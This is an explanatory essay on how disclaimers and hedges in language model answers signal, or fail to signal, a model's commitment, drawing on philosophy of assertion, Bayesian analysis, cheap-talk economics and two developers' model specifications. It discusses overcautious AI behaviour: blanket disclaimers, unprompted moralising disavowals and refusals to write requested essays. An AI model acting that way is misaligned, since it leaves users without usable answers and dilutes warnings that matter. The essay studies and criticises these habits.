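# Disclaimers as signs of non-endorsement in language model answers, and their overuse

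## What can a disclaimer say about a model's commitment?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often add disclaimers to their answers, such as "this is speculative", "as a thought experiment" or "this is not necessarily my view". A model uses a disclaimer to limit its commitment to what it writes, or its responsibility for it. Disclaimers are useful between people. A colleague who says "I'm only guessing", for example, warns the listener not to book a flight based on the guess. Models have learned the same phrases from human writing, but it takes some argument to establish what the phrases could indicate about a model.

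### One essay, four answers

Suppose a user asks for a persuasive essay in favour of limiting city buildings to three storeys, and the model returns a confident essay with no disclaimer. The user learns very little about the model's own position, because the request explains why the essay is one-sided. If a neighbour later receives the essay by email, nothing in the text shows that somebody requested it, so the neighbour may well take it for the writer's considered opinion.

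The model might instead begin, "Here is the case for a three-storey limit." This is a frame, a remark that presents text as something other than the speaker's assertion. The neighbour can now also tell that the essay gives one side, though neither reader can tell whether the model agrees with it.

A hedge weakens an assertion without withdrawing it. When a model writes "A three-storey limit would probably make streets more pleasant, though I am less sure about rents", it is still making a claim in its own voice. The hedged answer therefore commits the model to more than the framed one does, and a reader who treats both simply as signs of caution will misread one of them.

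The model might instead close with a disavowal, such as "This essay does not reflect my view," which denies endorsement outright. This leaves open whether the model thinks the limit is a bad idea or has no view on it, and the difference would matter a good deal to a city councillor looking for advice.

"Assertion" has its usual philosophical sense in these definitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021) describes asserting as claiming that something is the case, and one should add that the speaker makes the claim in their own voice. Endorsement is wider, since one can endorse an argument or a plan as well as a claim, and to endorse any of them is to stand behind it and not merely produce it. The difference matters for how far a disclaimer reaches. Say the framed essay contains the sentence "A three-storey block can do without a lift." The frame withholds endorsement from the conclusion,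 yet most readers would be annoyed to find that the model had made up the point about lifts. They assume that it offers the premises as fact and only the conclusion as advocacy, a line that frames and disavowals rarely draw. (Anthropic, which develops Claude, distinguishes in a similar spirit between sincere and performative assertions.)

Two other kinds of notice often appear with these remarks. "I am not a doctor" is a notice of liability, about qualifications and who is responsible for the consequences. A model can attach it to a claim about aspirin that it would repeat every time. "As an AI" is a notice of identity, which identifies the kind of thing that produced the text. Neither weakens any particular claim. The confusion comes from sentences that combine a notice of identity with a disavowal, such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions".

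### What "this is speculative" may report

Even within one kind of disclaimer, the same wording can mean different things. When "this is speculative" appears above the essay's paragraph on rents, the model may think the claim is about as likely to be true as false. Its best guess may instead be fairly firm, but few cities have tried such a limit and nobody has good data. Or the phrase may be there to prevent later complaints, regardless of the odds or the data.

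The handbook chapter *Hedged Assertion* (Benton and van Elswyk, 2020) distinguishes attitudinal hedges from evidential ones. Attitudinal hedges, such as "I think" or "I suspect", indicate that the speaker has a weak attitude towards the claim. Evidential hedges, such as "reportedly" or "perhaps", indicate that the speaker's evidence comes from a source that people typically regard as unreliable. In *Hedged testimony*, van Elswyk distinguishes blame avoidance from both. A speaker who opens with "Don't hold me to this" or "You didn't hear this from me" tries to shed responsibility or protect a reputation, and may know that the claim is true.

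Van Elswyk argues for keeping these apart, concluding that hedging persists because it alerts the hearer to epistemic risk and that lighter responsibility is a side effect. The linguist McCready had proposed that people hedge to manage their reputations, forgoing credit if the claim proves true and escaping damage if it proves false. Van Elswyk objects that this gives listeners no benefit. Listeners are speakers too and know the motive, so they would suspect either deception or a claim too weak for the speaker to stand behind. Hedged remarks would then provide no evidence, listeners would stop responding to them, and speakers would have no reason to keep making them. If Van Elswyk is right, a phrase that a model produces only to forestall complaints just looks like a hedge, and readers gain nothing by attending to it.

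Follow-up questions can often separate the cases. A user can ask the model how likely the claim about rents is, and then what evidence there is for it. If the model answers "about 90 per cent" to the first question, the original remark was not a sign of low confidence.

### Hedging in linguistics and philosophy

In *Parenthetical verbs*, Urmson (1952) examined verbs such as "believe", "suppose" and "guess", which a speaker can add to a sentence as an aside. In Urmson's example "Your house is very old, I suppose", discussed in the blog commentary *Grice and Urmson* (2012), the claim is about the house, and "I suppose" helps the hearer assess that claim without being part of it. *Observations on embedding verbs, evidentiality, and presupposition* points out that the verb can also do this when it comes first. In "I think the house is old", the main point may still be that the house is old, while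 "I think" indicates the claim's source and reliability.

The word "hedge" entered linguistics with a different meaning. Lakoff (1973), in *Hedges*, applied it to words "whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy", such as "sort of", "technically" and "strictly speaking". Lakoff started from the idea that membership of a category comes in degrees. A robin is a bird, a penguin is less of one, and a bat is hardly one at all, so "sort of a bird" suits a penguin but is false of a robin. Such words change the content of the claim, so somebody who says that a three-storey building is "sort of tall" may be entirely sure of it. Benton and van Elswyk reserve the term for expressions that weaken the speaker's commitment, which is the sense that matters for disclaimers.

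Some words, such as "probably", can either hedge a claim or be part of what is claimed, depending on the question. If a model is asked "Will a height limit raise rents?" and answers "It probably will", it makes a weakened claim about rents. The same answer to "How likely is a height limit to raise rents?" is a full-strength claim about a probability. Benton and van Elswyk show this with a pair of dialogues about who left a party. Anyone who uses a word list to count hedges in model answers will therefore count some plain assertions as hedged.

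They argue that a hedge weakens a claim from knowledge, based on which sentences can be combined. A speaker can say "Jane left the party, perhaps, but I don't know", while "Jane left the party, perhaps, and I know she did" sounds odd. "Jane left the party, but I don't know whether she did" is close to self-contradiction. Van Elswyk's *Hedging in discourse* turns this into an account of signals, in which a plain declarative sentence signals by default that the speaker knows what it states, and a hedge overrides that default. A hedge is therefore informative because it contrasts with the unhedged sentences around it.

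On rival views, a plain assertion requires belief, reasonable belief, certainty, or just truth, rather than knowledge. A language model that is right nine times out of ten on some kind of question arguably does not know the answers, so on the knowledge view it should hedge every one of them. If reasonable belief is enough, it can answer plainly.

Commitment also has three parts, which Green's *Assertion and Convention* calls liability, frankness and fidelity. Liability means that the speaker is right or wrong depending on whether the claim is true. Frankness is sincerity, which for an assertion requires believing the claim. Fidelity is following through, for instance by giving reasons when challenged or acting as if the claim were true. A conjecture carries the same liability as an assertion but requires less frankness and fidelity. The speaker needs only some reason to think the claim is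 true and some justification to offer if challenged. A sheer guess carries liability but requires no frankness or fidelity. A supposition doesn't even carry liability, because the speaker only means to work out what follows from it.

On this scheme, a hedge moves a sentence from assertion towards conjecture, while "as a thought experiment" turns it into supposition. Green adds that someone who asserts one thing, and conjectures that a second follows from it, has committed to the second only as a conjecture. This applies well to long answers. If the essay asserts that low buildings let in more sun, but hedges the claim that more sun makes shops busier, it has only conjectured that low buildings make shops busier. A final paragraph that states this flatly claims more than the argument supports.

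None of these markers can guarantee anything about a model's commitment. Davidson (1997), in *Komunikacja i konwencje*, the Polish translation of the 1984 essay "Communication and Convention", illustrates why with an actor who has to shout "Fire!" as convincingly as possible in a play. When a real fire breaks out, the actor shouts the same words at the audience in vain. The special sign for assertion proposed by the logician Gottlob Frege would not have helped, because the actor would already have been using it as part of the performance. A conventional sign of sincerity would also fail, because every liar would use it.

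Disclaimers face a milder form of the problem. People can mark speech as unserious, for example with "once upon a time", and this works because they usually want the audience to notice. But the words alone prove nothing about the speaker. A model can print the same disclaimer whether it favours or opposes the height limit. The disclaimer's value as evidence depends on whether the model includes it only in some cases, and on how those cases differ from the rest.

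### Three ways to measure a model's commitment

To find such a difference, researchers need a measure of commitment that does not rely on the disclaimer. The simplest is to remove the frame and see how the model answers and acts. A researcher could open a fresh conversation and ask, "Should cities limit buildings to three storeys?" A better test is to ask for a zoning code for a growing town without giving any instruction about height. If the model allows ten storeys throughout, the essay did not express a view that the model acts on. This comes close to Green's fidelity. However, a direct question can itself influence the answer. The model may lean towards what the questioner seems to want, or decline to take sides on a political matter, and a refusal does not measure commitment.

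Agreement among repeated samples gives a second measure. Models usually choose each token, a word or piece of a word, partly at random, so the same question can bring different answers. If 45 answers out of 50 reject the height limit, the model is more committed than if 26 do. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, use this frequency as one signal of confidence on multiple-choice questions and set it beside the model's hedges, the percentages it states, and its token probabilities. The token method needs no repetition. It takes the log-probability ℓ that the model assigns to each of the four answer letters and rescales so that the four sum to one:

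p(k) = exp(ℓ_k) / [exp(ℓ_A) + exp(ℓ_B) + exp(ℓ_C) + exp(ℓ_D)]

If the letters receive probabilities of 0.60, 0.15, 0.03 and 0.02, with the rest going to other tokens, the model's confidence in the first answer is 0.60/0.80, or 75 per cent. Both methods measure what the model tends to output, and both depend on asking the right question. Asking for the persuasive essay fifty times will produce fifty essays in favour of the limit, which shows only that the model follows instructions.

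The remaining measure uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes in each layer on the way to an answer. Researchers record these while the model reads statements already known to be true or false, then fit a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from the activations. They then apply the probe to a claim with and without its frame. This method doesn't rely on the wording of the answer, but the probe may detect something that merely correlates with truth, such as familiar phrasing. It also works much better for some claims than others. Researchers can fit a probe on true and false statements about lifts, but the claim that cities ought to stay low has no agreed label.

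A hedge is faithful if its strength matches the model's own confidence, whether or not the claim is true. We can check this with any of these measures, but the match can only be rough because a phrase suggests a range of confidence levels. When Terranova and colleagues asked ten people to mark the lowest and highest confidence that English phrases suggested, the average gap was about 23 percentage points. The measures also differ in how well they track accuracy, so a hedge may look faithful by one and unfaithful by another.

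### Whether models assert anything

A sceptic will object that if a language model asserts nothing, it has no commitment for a disclaimer to limit. This objection can draw on Green's account of human speech, in which assertion depends on intention and nobody can assert something inadvertently. A sleepwalker who mumbles "It's raining outside", for example, has asserted nothing about the weather. On this account, if models have no intentions, they assert nothing in their essays or in disclaimers such as "this does not reflect my view".

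One response is to deny that the speaker's actual state of mind matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention*, a supplement to its entry on assertion, reports the philosopher Kotatko's view that an utterance's force depends on the intention the speaker counts as having in the context. By that standard, a chatbot that answers a factual question plainly could count as asserting. But according to the supplement, it is hard to say which convention is in force for a speaker without bringing mental states back in, and a model's mental states are the point in dispute.

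The better reply, to my mind the decisive one for practical purposes, leaves the metaphysics alone.

A councillor reading the essay still has to decide which sentences to rely on, whatever the model is. Green holds that assertion exists because it supports the reliable transmission of information, and that a signal can have a purpose nobody intended, as a heart does in pumping blood. A model's "probably" could be a signal in that sense if training had shaped it to accompany low confidence, but it signals nothing about confidence if training shaped it to please raters or to spare the developer trouble.

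Researchers can test which of these holds without first settling whether models believe anything. They can check whether claims marked "probably" turn out false more often than plain ones, and whether the model abandons a framed claim when someone asks about it directly. This reply to the sceptic works better for hedges than for disavowals, because a disavowal mentions "my view", and the sceptic denies that the model has one. From a disavowal, a reader could safely predict at most that the model would not recommend the three-storey limit if asked directly.

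## How does overuse reduce what a disclaimer tells the reader?

If a model attached "this is speculative" to every answer, readers could not use the phrase to pick out the speculative ones. Most overuse is less extreme. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much readers can still learn from a partly overused disclaimer. They can learn something only if the disclaimer is more frequent on text the model does not stand behind than on text it does.

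### Two models and a thousand answers

Call an answer uncommitted if the model does not stand behind it, as judged by repeated samples or some other measure that ignores the disclaimer. The likelihood ratio (LR) is the disclaimer's frequency on uncommitted answers divided by its frequency on committed ones:

LR = P(disclaimer | uncommitted) / P(disclaimer | committed)

Bayes' rule then gives the odds that an answer with a disclaimer is uncommitted:

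odds after seeing the disclaimer = odds before × LR

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were, however grave the wording.

Suppose a town council has 1,000 answers from a model, 200 of them uncommitted. The model puts disclaimers on 90 per cent of the uncommitted answers and 10 per cent of the rest, a likelihood ratio of 9. Of the 260 disclaimers, 180 are on uncommitted answers, so a disclaimer raises the chance that an answer is uncommitted from 20 per cent to about 69 per cent.

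A second, more cautious model puts disclaimers on 95 per cent of its uncommitted answers and on 80 per cent of the rest. It produces 830 disclaimers, 190 of them on uncommitted answers, so a disclaimer raises the chance that an answer is uncommitted only to about 23 per cent. A councillor who reads these disclaimers as if they came from the first model will distrust many sound answers.

| | First model | Second model |
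|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 260 | 830 |
| Likelihood ratio of a disclaimer | 9 | about 1.2 |
| Chance of "uncommitted" with a disclaimer | 69% | 23% |
| Chance of "uncommitted" without one | 3% | 6% |
| Mutual information | 0.36 bits | 0.02 bits |

Plain answers, those without a disclaimer, also become less reassuring. The second model gives only 10 uncommitted plain answers, half as many as the first, but they make up a larger share of its plain answers: 10 in 170, against 20 in 740. A plain answer from the second model still lowers the chance that the answer is uncommitted from 20 per cent to 6, but only about one in six of its answers is plain.

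Mutual information combines the two cases. It is the average amount by which the reader's uncertainty falls on learning whether an answer has a disclaimer. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin:

I = Σ P(c, d) × log₂ [P(c, d) / (P(c) × P(d))]

Here c is either "committed" or "uncommitted", d is either "disclaimer" or "no disclaimer", and the sum runs over the four combinations. Each term compares how often a combination occurs with how often it would occur if the model placed its disclaimers at random. For the first model, uncommitted answers contribute 0.322 bits with a disclaimer and −0.058 without, while committed answers contribute −0.110 and 0.203. The total is about 0.36 bits. The reader starts with 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so the first model's disclaimers remove about half of it, while the second model's remove about 3 per cent.

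### What readers infer from a missing label

Experiments on fact-checking labels suggest some people read meaning into a missing label. In December 2016, Facebook began marking some false stories as "Disputed". In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 Americans 12 false and 12 true headlines. One group saw no labels, and the other saw a "Disputed" label on half of the false headlines. The labels lowered the average accuracy rating of labelled headlines from 0.220 to 0.187, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also raised the average rating of unlabelled false headlines from 0.220 to 0.229, and that of true headlines from 0.530 to 0.542.

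In a second experiment, researchers asked 1,568 people whether they would consider sharing each story. With no stamps, participants said yes to 29.8 per cent of false headlines. When three-quarters of the false headlines carried a red "FALSE" stamp, they said yes to 16.1 per cent of the stamped ones and 36.2 per cent of the unstamped ones. Pennycook and colleagues estimate that labelling fewer than about a third of false headlines increases belief in false news overall.

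Bayesian reasoning explains the effect. A story without a label may be unchecked, or it may have been checked and found true, so a reader who allows for the second possibility should believe it a little more. In the second experiment, 38.3 per cent of those who saw only "FALSE" stamps assumed that unstamped headlines had been verified. A third group also saw "TRUE" stamps on most of the true headlines, which removed the ambiguity. In that group, the share fell to 16.0 per cent, and willingness to share unstamped false headlines fell to 26.9 per cent, slightly below the level with no stamps.

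Two other studies did not find the effect. Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2021), in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, tested 2,994 people and found that "Disputed" and "Rated false" tags did not change belief in untagged headlines. Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025), in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, found no spillover from corrections that ordinary users had posted under false stories in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. Neither result is strong evidence against an effect this small. Clayton and colleagues collected less than a fifth as many ratings as the first Pennycook experiment. On the four-point scale that Altay and colleagues used, an effect of the original size would be about 0.03 points. Their two estimates for uncorrected false posts were 0.04 and −0.06, neither distinguishable from zero. A comment from a stranger also gives readers little reason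 to think that anyone has checked the other posts.

None of these experiments tested disclaimers in a model's own answers, so their effect sizes do not carry over to that case, but the inference readers draw from a missing label may carry over well. A claim may lack a fact-checker's label because the fact-checkers have a backlog, whereas a model could have hedged any sentence it wrote. If a long answer on zoning hedges only the paragraph about rents, a reader has some reason to take the other paragraphs as firm, and will be misled if the model is just as unsure of them.

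Labels can affect belief in unlabelled material without mentioning truth, so disclaimers about commitment may do so too. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study of labels that only identify images as AI-generated. Participants who saw them became more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made images. They also became more sceptical of true claims with labelled images, which is the harm one would expect from a needless disclaimer.

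Boilerplate disclaimers resemble a general warning about misleading articles that Clayton and colleagues also showed people before any headlines. The warning lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones. A warning that appears regardless of content is equally likely to accompany true and false claims (a likelihood ratio of 1), so it can make readers warier without helping them decide which claims to doubt.

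### Why a sender adds too many

Suppose a reviewer takes 50 points off an answer when a needed disclaimer is missing, but notices only half of these omissions. The reviewer also takes off 1 point for every disclaimer, needed or not. Omitting a needed disclaimer then loses the writer 25 points on average, so the writer scores best by adding one whenever the chance that it is needed is above 4 per cent. If the reviewer took nothing off for disclaimers, the writer would score best by adding one whenever there was any chance it was needed.

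Banks face the same choice when they report suspicious transfers. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, models a government that fines a bank for failing to report a transfer that turns out to be money laundering, but not for reporting an innocent one. The bank is never sure which transfers are which, and it files a report when

q × I × F > c

where q is the chance that the transfer is laundering, I is the chance that the government would uncover it without a report, F is the fine, and c is the cost of filing. Moderate fines make the bank look into its customers' transfers and report the suspicious ones. If the fine is high enough, the bank reports everything, and a report no longer changes the odds. The government then catches no more launderers than it would with no reports at all, and society has paid for the paperwork. According to Takáts, each report dilutes the value of all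 the others, and the bank bears none of that loss. Disclaimer inflation, a growth in disclaimers that lowers what each one tells the reader, works in the same way. It should also set in more easily, since a bank's report takes between half an hour and three hours to complete and a disclaimer takes a few words.

The evidence from banking is mixed. Takáts points out that in the United States fines and reports both rose while prosecutions for money laundering fell, although other changes in those years could also explain the fall. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that inspections led Italian banks to file more reports, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. This fits the model if those banks had been reporting too little, because pressure on a sender does harm only once the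 sender has run out of cases that deserve a report.

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, binds nobody and cannot be checked directly. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) shows that such a message can still be informative, using the example of a job applicant called Sally. An employer has one demanding job and one undemanding job. If Sally would be miserable in the job that doesn't suit her ability, she has no reason to lie about that ability, and the employer can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it regardless of her ability, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, and the employer learns nothing from the claim.

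A sender that cares only about avoiding blame is in Sally's second position, because it wants every reader to conclude "don't rely on this". *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves for a game of conflict that messages with no cost carry no information when every type of sender wants the same response. Even a tiny cost can restore some information if it differs between types of sender. Penalizing all disclaimers equally might therefore do less than penalizing needless ones more heavily.

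Most senders have mixed motives. A developer wants readers to rely on good answers, but also to be a little more careful than the evidence warrants. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that in such cases the sender can convey only a range in which the truth lies, and that the ranges get coarser as interests diverge. Suppose the doubt an answer deserves is evenly distributed from 0 to 1, and the sender wants the reader to feel 0.1 more doubt than that. By the formula in Wolitzky (2024), *Lecture 4*, at most two messages survive in equilibrium, a state in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour. One message covers doubt from 0 to 0.3 and the other covers everything above, and the reader responds to them with the midpoints, 0.15 and 0.65. The boundary is at 0.3 because a sender whose answer deserves that much doubt wants the reader to feel 0.4,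 which is equally far from both midpoints. A single hedge therefore covers 70 per cent of the scale, and distinctions such as that between "probably" and "at a guess" are lost. If the sender wants at least 0.25 more doubt than the answer deserves, only one message is left.

There is also always an equilibrium in which the messages mean nothing. If readers ignore disclaimers, a sender has no reason to place them carefully, and careless placement gives readers reason to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin consider this outcome absurd when sender and reader have the same interests, because people start from the usual meaning of words and then ask why the speaker would want others to believe them. They add that people lie less, and doubt each other less, than the theory predicts. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) cites evidence that receivers trust messages too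 much even when they know the sender's incentives. Some readers will therefore take an inflated disclaimer at face value and discard answers they could have used.

Training that penalises missing disclaimers more than needless ones would favour the same habit, even if the model never calculates any of this.

### When a needless disclaimer is worth its cost

Needless disclaimers may still be worthwhile where errors are severe. If relying on an answer the model doesn't endorse about the load on a balcony could kill somebody, a few hundred unnecessary checks seem justified. Mutual information can't settle this, because it doesn't measure how much harm a mistake does.

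Suppose the council in the invented example checks every answer that has a disclaimer. Moving from the first model to the second would mean 570 more checks and catch 10 more uncommitted answers, or one for every 57 checks. If the council instead stayed with the first model and also checked some of its plain answers at random, it would catch one for every 37 checks on average. A council that knows these rates would therefore do better with random checks than with the second model's extra disclaimers, even for high-stakes questions such as those about balconies.

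The reply works better for a model whose extra disclaimers fall mostly where they might be needed. A third model might put disclaimers on 99 per cent of uncommitted answers and 40 per cent of the rest. Its signal would carry about 0.21 bits, less than the first model's. But the council would make 258 more checks than with the first model and catch 18 more uncommitted answers, about one for every 14 extra checks. If relying on an uncommitted answer does more harm than making 14 extra checks, the council should prefer the third model, even though most of its disclaimers are needless.

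Readers rarely spot-check answers that carry no disclaimer, so putting one on every answer might still prompt some checks, but only if readers keep responding to it. In *Efficient Warnings, Not "Wolf or Puppy" Warnings*, Robinson, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2016) argue that they often do not. Product warnings fail to separate serious risks (wolves) from mild ones (puppies), they argue, and people who have mostly encountered mild risks ignore the warning when the risk is serious. Their examples include mercury in seafood and California's Proposition 65. They want the wording of warnings at least to distinguish serious risks from mild ones, which a uniform "this may be inaccurate" does not do.

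Takáts also concludes that fines for missed reports should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. A government investigates worse crimes more, so a bank that doesn't report them is already more likely to be caught, and a higher fine pushes it into reporting everything. If people also scrutinise a model's answers about balconies more closely than its answers about street names, they will notice more of the disclaimers missing from the balcony answers. A heavier penalty for each missing disclaimer could then lead to blanket disclaimers, which make the dangerous answers hard to find.

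## What do model specifications ask for?

Model specifications are documents in which developers set out how they want their models to behave, and two of them discuss disclaimers in some detail. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, published its first Model Spec in 2024 and has revised it several times. Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026. Both companies want their models to admit doubt when it matters and otherwise just answer, but OpenAI specifies more in advance. Its *Model Spec* (2025) contains many short sample replies, labelled as compliant, as having minor issues or as violations. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith rely more on explanation and leave more to the model's judgement.

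The OpenAI samples below come from the edition of 27 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), a December 2025 revision added principles for users under 18, and an August 2026 revision clarified how models should handle false premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both also made smaller edits, so some of the wording may have changed. Every edition describes a target for model behavior, usually up to three months ahead of what OpenAI's models currently do, according to the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

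### When a model should hedge

OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. Hedging is more warranted when the model is less sure and when a wrong answer would do more harm. For example, a builder who asks what load a balcony can bear needs to know about the model's doubts, but a novelist who wants a plausible street name doesn't need to hear that the model is unsure when the street was built.

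The rule calls for a hedge if it would or should change the reader's decision. An anxious reader would discard a sound answer at the first "probably", although such a small doubt shouldn't change the decision. A hurried reader would ignore even a serious warning that should change it. The rule therefore calls for a hedge in both cases. That seems right for the hurried reader, but a rule with only "should" would serve the anxious reader better.

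OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and finally a confident wrong answer. This gives an order without any distances, and the distances determine how often a model should hedge. Let V be the value of an outcome and p the chance that the answer is right. Hedging is then better than answering plainly when

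(1 − p) × [V(hedged wrong) − V(confident wrong)] > p × [V(confident right) − V(hedged right)]

The left side is what a hedge saves when the answer is wrong, and the right side is what it costs when the answer is right, each weighted by its probability. Here are two invented sets of values that both respect OpenAI's order:

| | Everyday question | Dangerous question |
|---|---|---|
| Confident right answer | 10 | 10 |
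| Hedged right answer | 8 | 8 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged wrong answer | −4 | −16 |
| Confident wrong answer | −10 | −40 |
| Decline if the chance of being right is below | 33% | 67% |
| Answer plainly if it is above | 75% | 92% |

A model that is 80 per cent sure should therefore answer the everyday question plainly and hedge the dangerous one. Two developers could adopt the same ranking and still train models that hedge at very different rates. But the ranking does rule out hedging what the model knows, because a hedged right answer ranks below a confident one.

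Some of OpenAI's samples involve MD5 hashes, strings of 32 characters that a standard procedure computes from a text. The hash of "hello" appears all over the web, so a model can recall it, and OpenAI accepts the correct hash alone as an answer. If the model adds "If I remember correctly" before the same hash, OpenAI considers the reply to have minor issues. But it accepts a longer reply in which the model recommends a proper tool and explains that it recalls the hash because programming tutorials often use it. This reply is more cautious, but it also helps the user judge the answer. Few web pages contain the hash of "gremlin", so the model should say that it isn't sure. OpenAI treats a wrong hash as a violation even if the model says "I believe" first, and as a worse violation if it doesn't.

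A missing hedge can also be a violation. In another sample, a user asks for a poem whose lines all have exactly 9 or 13 syllables, which a model may miscount. OpenAI wants the model to add that the user may want to check the count, and marks a response without that note as a violation.

The example closest to "this is speculative" concerns an invented company, Acme, that wants to buy another company. When a user asks why, the model violates the specification if it states a motive as fact, or if it replies that "it's all just speculation at this point" and offers no motive. In the compliant reply, the model gives the motive that reports suggest, adds another that "might" apply, and notes that neither company has confirmed anything. The user gets an answer and learns which claims are doubtful and why.

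By default, OpenAI wants models to express doubt in ordinary phrases such as "I think" and to avoid percentages unless asked. These phrases are easier to read than percentages but less precise. The ranges that Terranova and colleagues measured for them are so wide that the same phrase can apply both to an answer that a user should check and to one that needs no checking.

### Opinions and sides

When a user asks for an opinion, OpenAI wants the model to present its response as inherently subjective rather than uncertain. Suppose a user asks which of two shopfronts looks better. The disclaimer in "I'd pick the brick one, but it's a matter of taste" lets the user know that further research won't settle the question, whereas "It might be the brick one" suggests there is a right answer that the model hasn't found.

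Many questions call for both a prediction and a value judgement. Whether a town should limit its buildings to three storeys depends partly on how the limit would affect rents, and evidence could change a model's answer to that. It also depends on how much rent people should be willing to pay for a sunny street. A good answer would hedge the prediction and present the trade-off as a judgement. A single "this is just my opinion" at the end would wrongly suggest that the effect on rents is also a matter of taste.

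OpenAI's instructions are harder to reconcile on moral and political questions, where the model should not take a side by default. If a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, OpenAI accepts either a reply that it has no opinions on the matter or "I believe that it's a complex topic" followed by a summary of the arguments. OpenAI also states elsewhere that the assistant has no personal opinions at all, in which case the rule about subjective opinions would never apply. The rules are consistent only if an "opinion" in that rule means the answer a model gives when someone asks for one. But then users learn little from "I don't have any opinions on that" about what the model would answer if they insisted.

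OpenAI has a separate rule for users who press a model to pick a side. The model should remind them that its response doesn't necessarily reflect its developer's point of view. This disclaimer protects the company but doesn't show whether the model endorses the answer. The rule's example of a compliant reply omits the disclaimer. In that example, a user claims that they will be punished unless the model picks a side in a debate, and the model says it is flipping an imaginary coin, which lands on "YES". I think the coin toss is a better disclaimer than the one in the rule, since nobody would mistake it for a considered view.

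A business that builds a product on OpenAI's models can remove the disclaimer. If it instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, the compliant reply to the same question begins with "No" and argues the case without a disclaimer. Replying that the model has no opinions is then a violation. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction, and adds that its usage policies forbid some forms of intentional deception. A user who doesn't know about the instruction sees what looks like a plain assertion, and can't tell whether it is the model's default answer or one the business asked for.

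### Essays on request

One of OpenAI's examples is a request for an essay in favour of three-storey cities. The compliant reply starts arguing in the first sentence, with no opening disclaimer. The sample breaks off after two sentences, so it doesn't show whether a disclaimer at the end would be acceptable.

Another user asks for an argument that Stalin was a good leader. The compliant reply introduces aspects of his leadership that people could see as effective, "though not necessarily ‘good’ in a moral sense", and mentions the millions of deaths his regime caused. This frames the argument, but it also narrows the claim from Stalin being a good leader to his being an effective one.

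In both pairs of samples, the violation is a refusal to write the essay. Both Stalin replies contain the same warning about collectivisation, purges and the gulag, but OpenAI accepts only the one with an essay. It doesn't grade a Stalin essay without the warning or a building essay with one, so the samples don't establish that controversial essays need a disclaimer and mild ones don't. OpenAI's general rule against excessive disclaimers would presumably count against a building essay with a warning, but it is unclear whether a model should add one for subjects between these two, such as abolishing inheritance or defending a colonial railway.

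Askell and Carlsmith distinguish sincere assertions, which are genuine first-person claims that something is true, from performative assertions, which both sides know are not direct expressions of the speaker's own views. They apply honesty norms only to sincere assertions, so Claude isn't lying when it writes a requested persuasive essay whose conclusion it rejects. It may add a caveat that the essay doesn't reflect its considered views, but it doesn't have to.

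They treat questions that presuppose a practice in a similar way. If a user asks what a tarot card means, Claude can explain its meaning in tarot reading without discussing whether tarot can predict anything. The context makes clear that explaining the card is not endorsing tarot. If the user then asks whether the cards really predict the future, Claude's answer is a sincere assertion and has to be honest.

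OpenAI makes a similar distinction but uses a different test. In its example, a user writing a satirical article asks for made-up government statistics, and the model supplies a false unemployment rate. OpenAI comments that this isn't lying if the user has no reasonable expectation of truth. The two tests can give different results when a user is confused. Suppose a user asks for an essay arguing for a height limit and then mistakes it for the model's advice. The essay passes OpenAI's test because a reasonable user wouldn't have made that mistake. But it doesn't meet Anthropic's definition of a performative assertion, because the user doesn't know that the essay isn't a direct expression of the model's view. Anthropic's definition therefore gives Claude more reason to add a caveat when a user seems confused.

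Neither test covers the neighbour who receives the essay by email, because both concern the person in the conversation. A caveat helps the neighbour only if it is part of the essay. The problem is worse when no person reads the model's reply before it is published. When a program will process the output, OpenAI wants the model to return exactly what was requested, with no surrounding text. In one example, adding "Sure!" before web code is a violation. If a town's website automatically published essays obtained this way, the readers who know least about the original request would see no framing note around the essay.

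Under Anthropic's definition, one could read every sentence of the three-storey essay as performative, including its premise that a low block can do without a lift. OpenAI asks models to make sure their factual claims are correct, except where a reasonable user would not expect truth. Its examples are creative writing, role-play and counterfactual reasoning. Persuasive essays aren't among them, which suggests that the essay can omit a disclaimer only if the claim about lifts is true.

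### Disavowals that nobody requested

OpenAI is stricter about unprompted disavowals. In one sample conversation, a user asks, "So you know how the Earth is flat?" The reply that OpenAI marks as a violation begins with an apology and a statement that the model "cannot agree with or endorse" the claim. In the compliant reply, the model mentions that some people believe this, reports the scientific consensus that the Earth is roughly a sphere, and asks why the user is interested. In another sample, a user asks whether it is bad to take fentanyl twice a week, and the violation is the model's reply that it "cannot in good conscience endorse or encourage" fentanyl use.

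OpenAI gives no reason for either label, but its comment on another example suggests a likely one. In that example, the model refuses to write racist jokes and declares that it can't in good conscience condone racism, a refusal OpenAI calls "judgmental and preachy". The two fentanyl replies also differ in content, since the rejected one leaves out the treatment and support that the compliant one suggests. The flat-Earth replies are easier to compare because both correct the mistake.

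In both cases, the compliant reply still disagrees with the user or warns them, but it cites the shape of the Earth or the danger of an overdose instead of stating what the model is willing to endorse. Readers can check such claims, which makes them more useful than a report of what a chatbot endorses.

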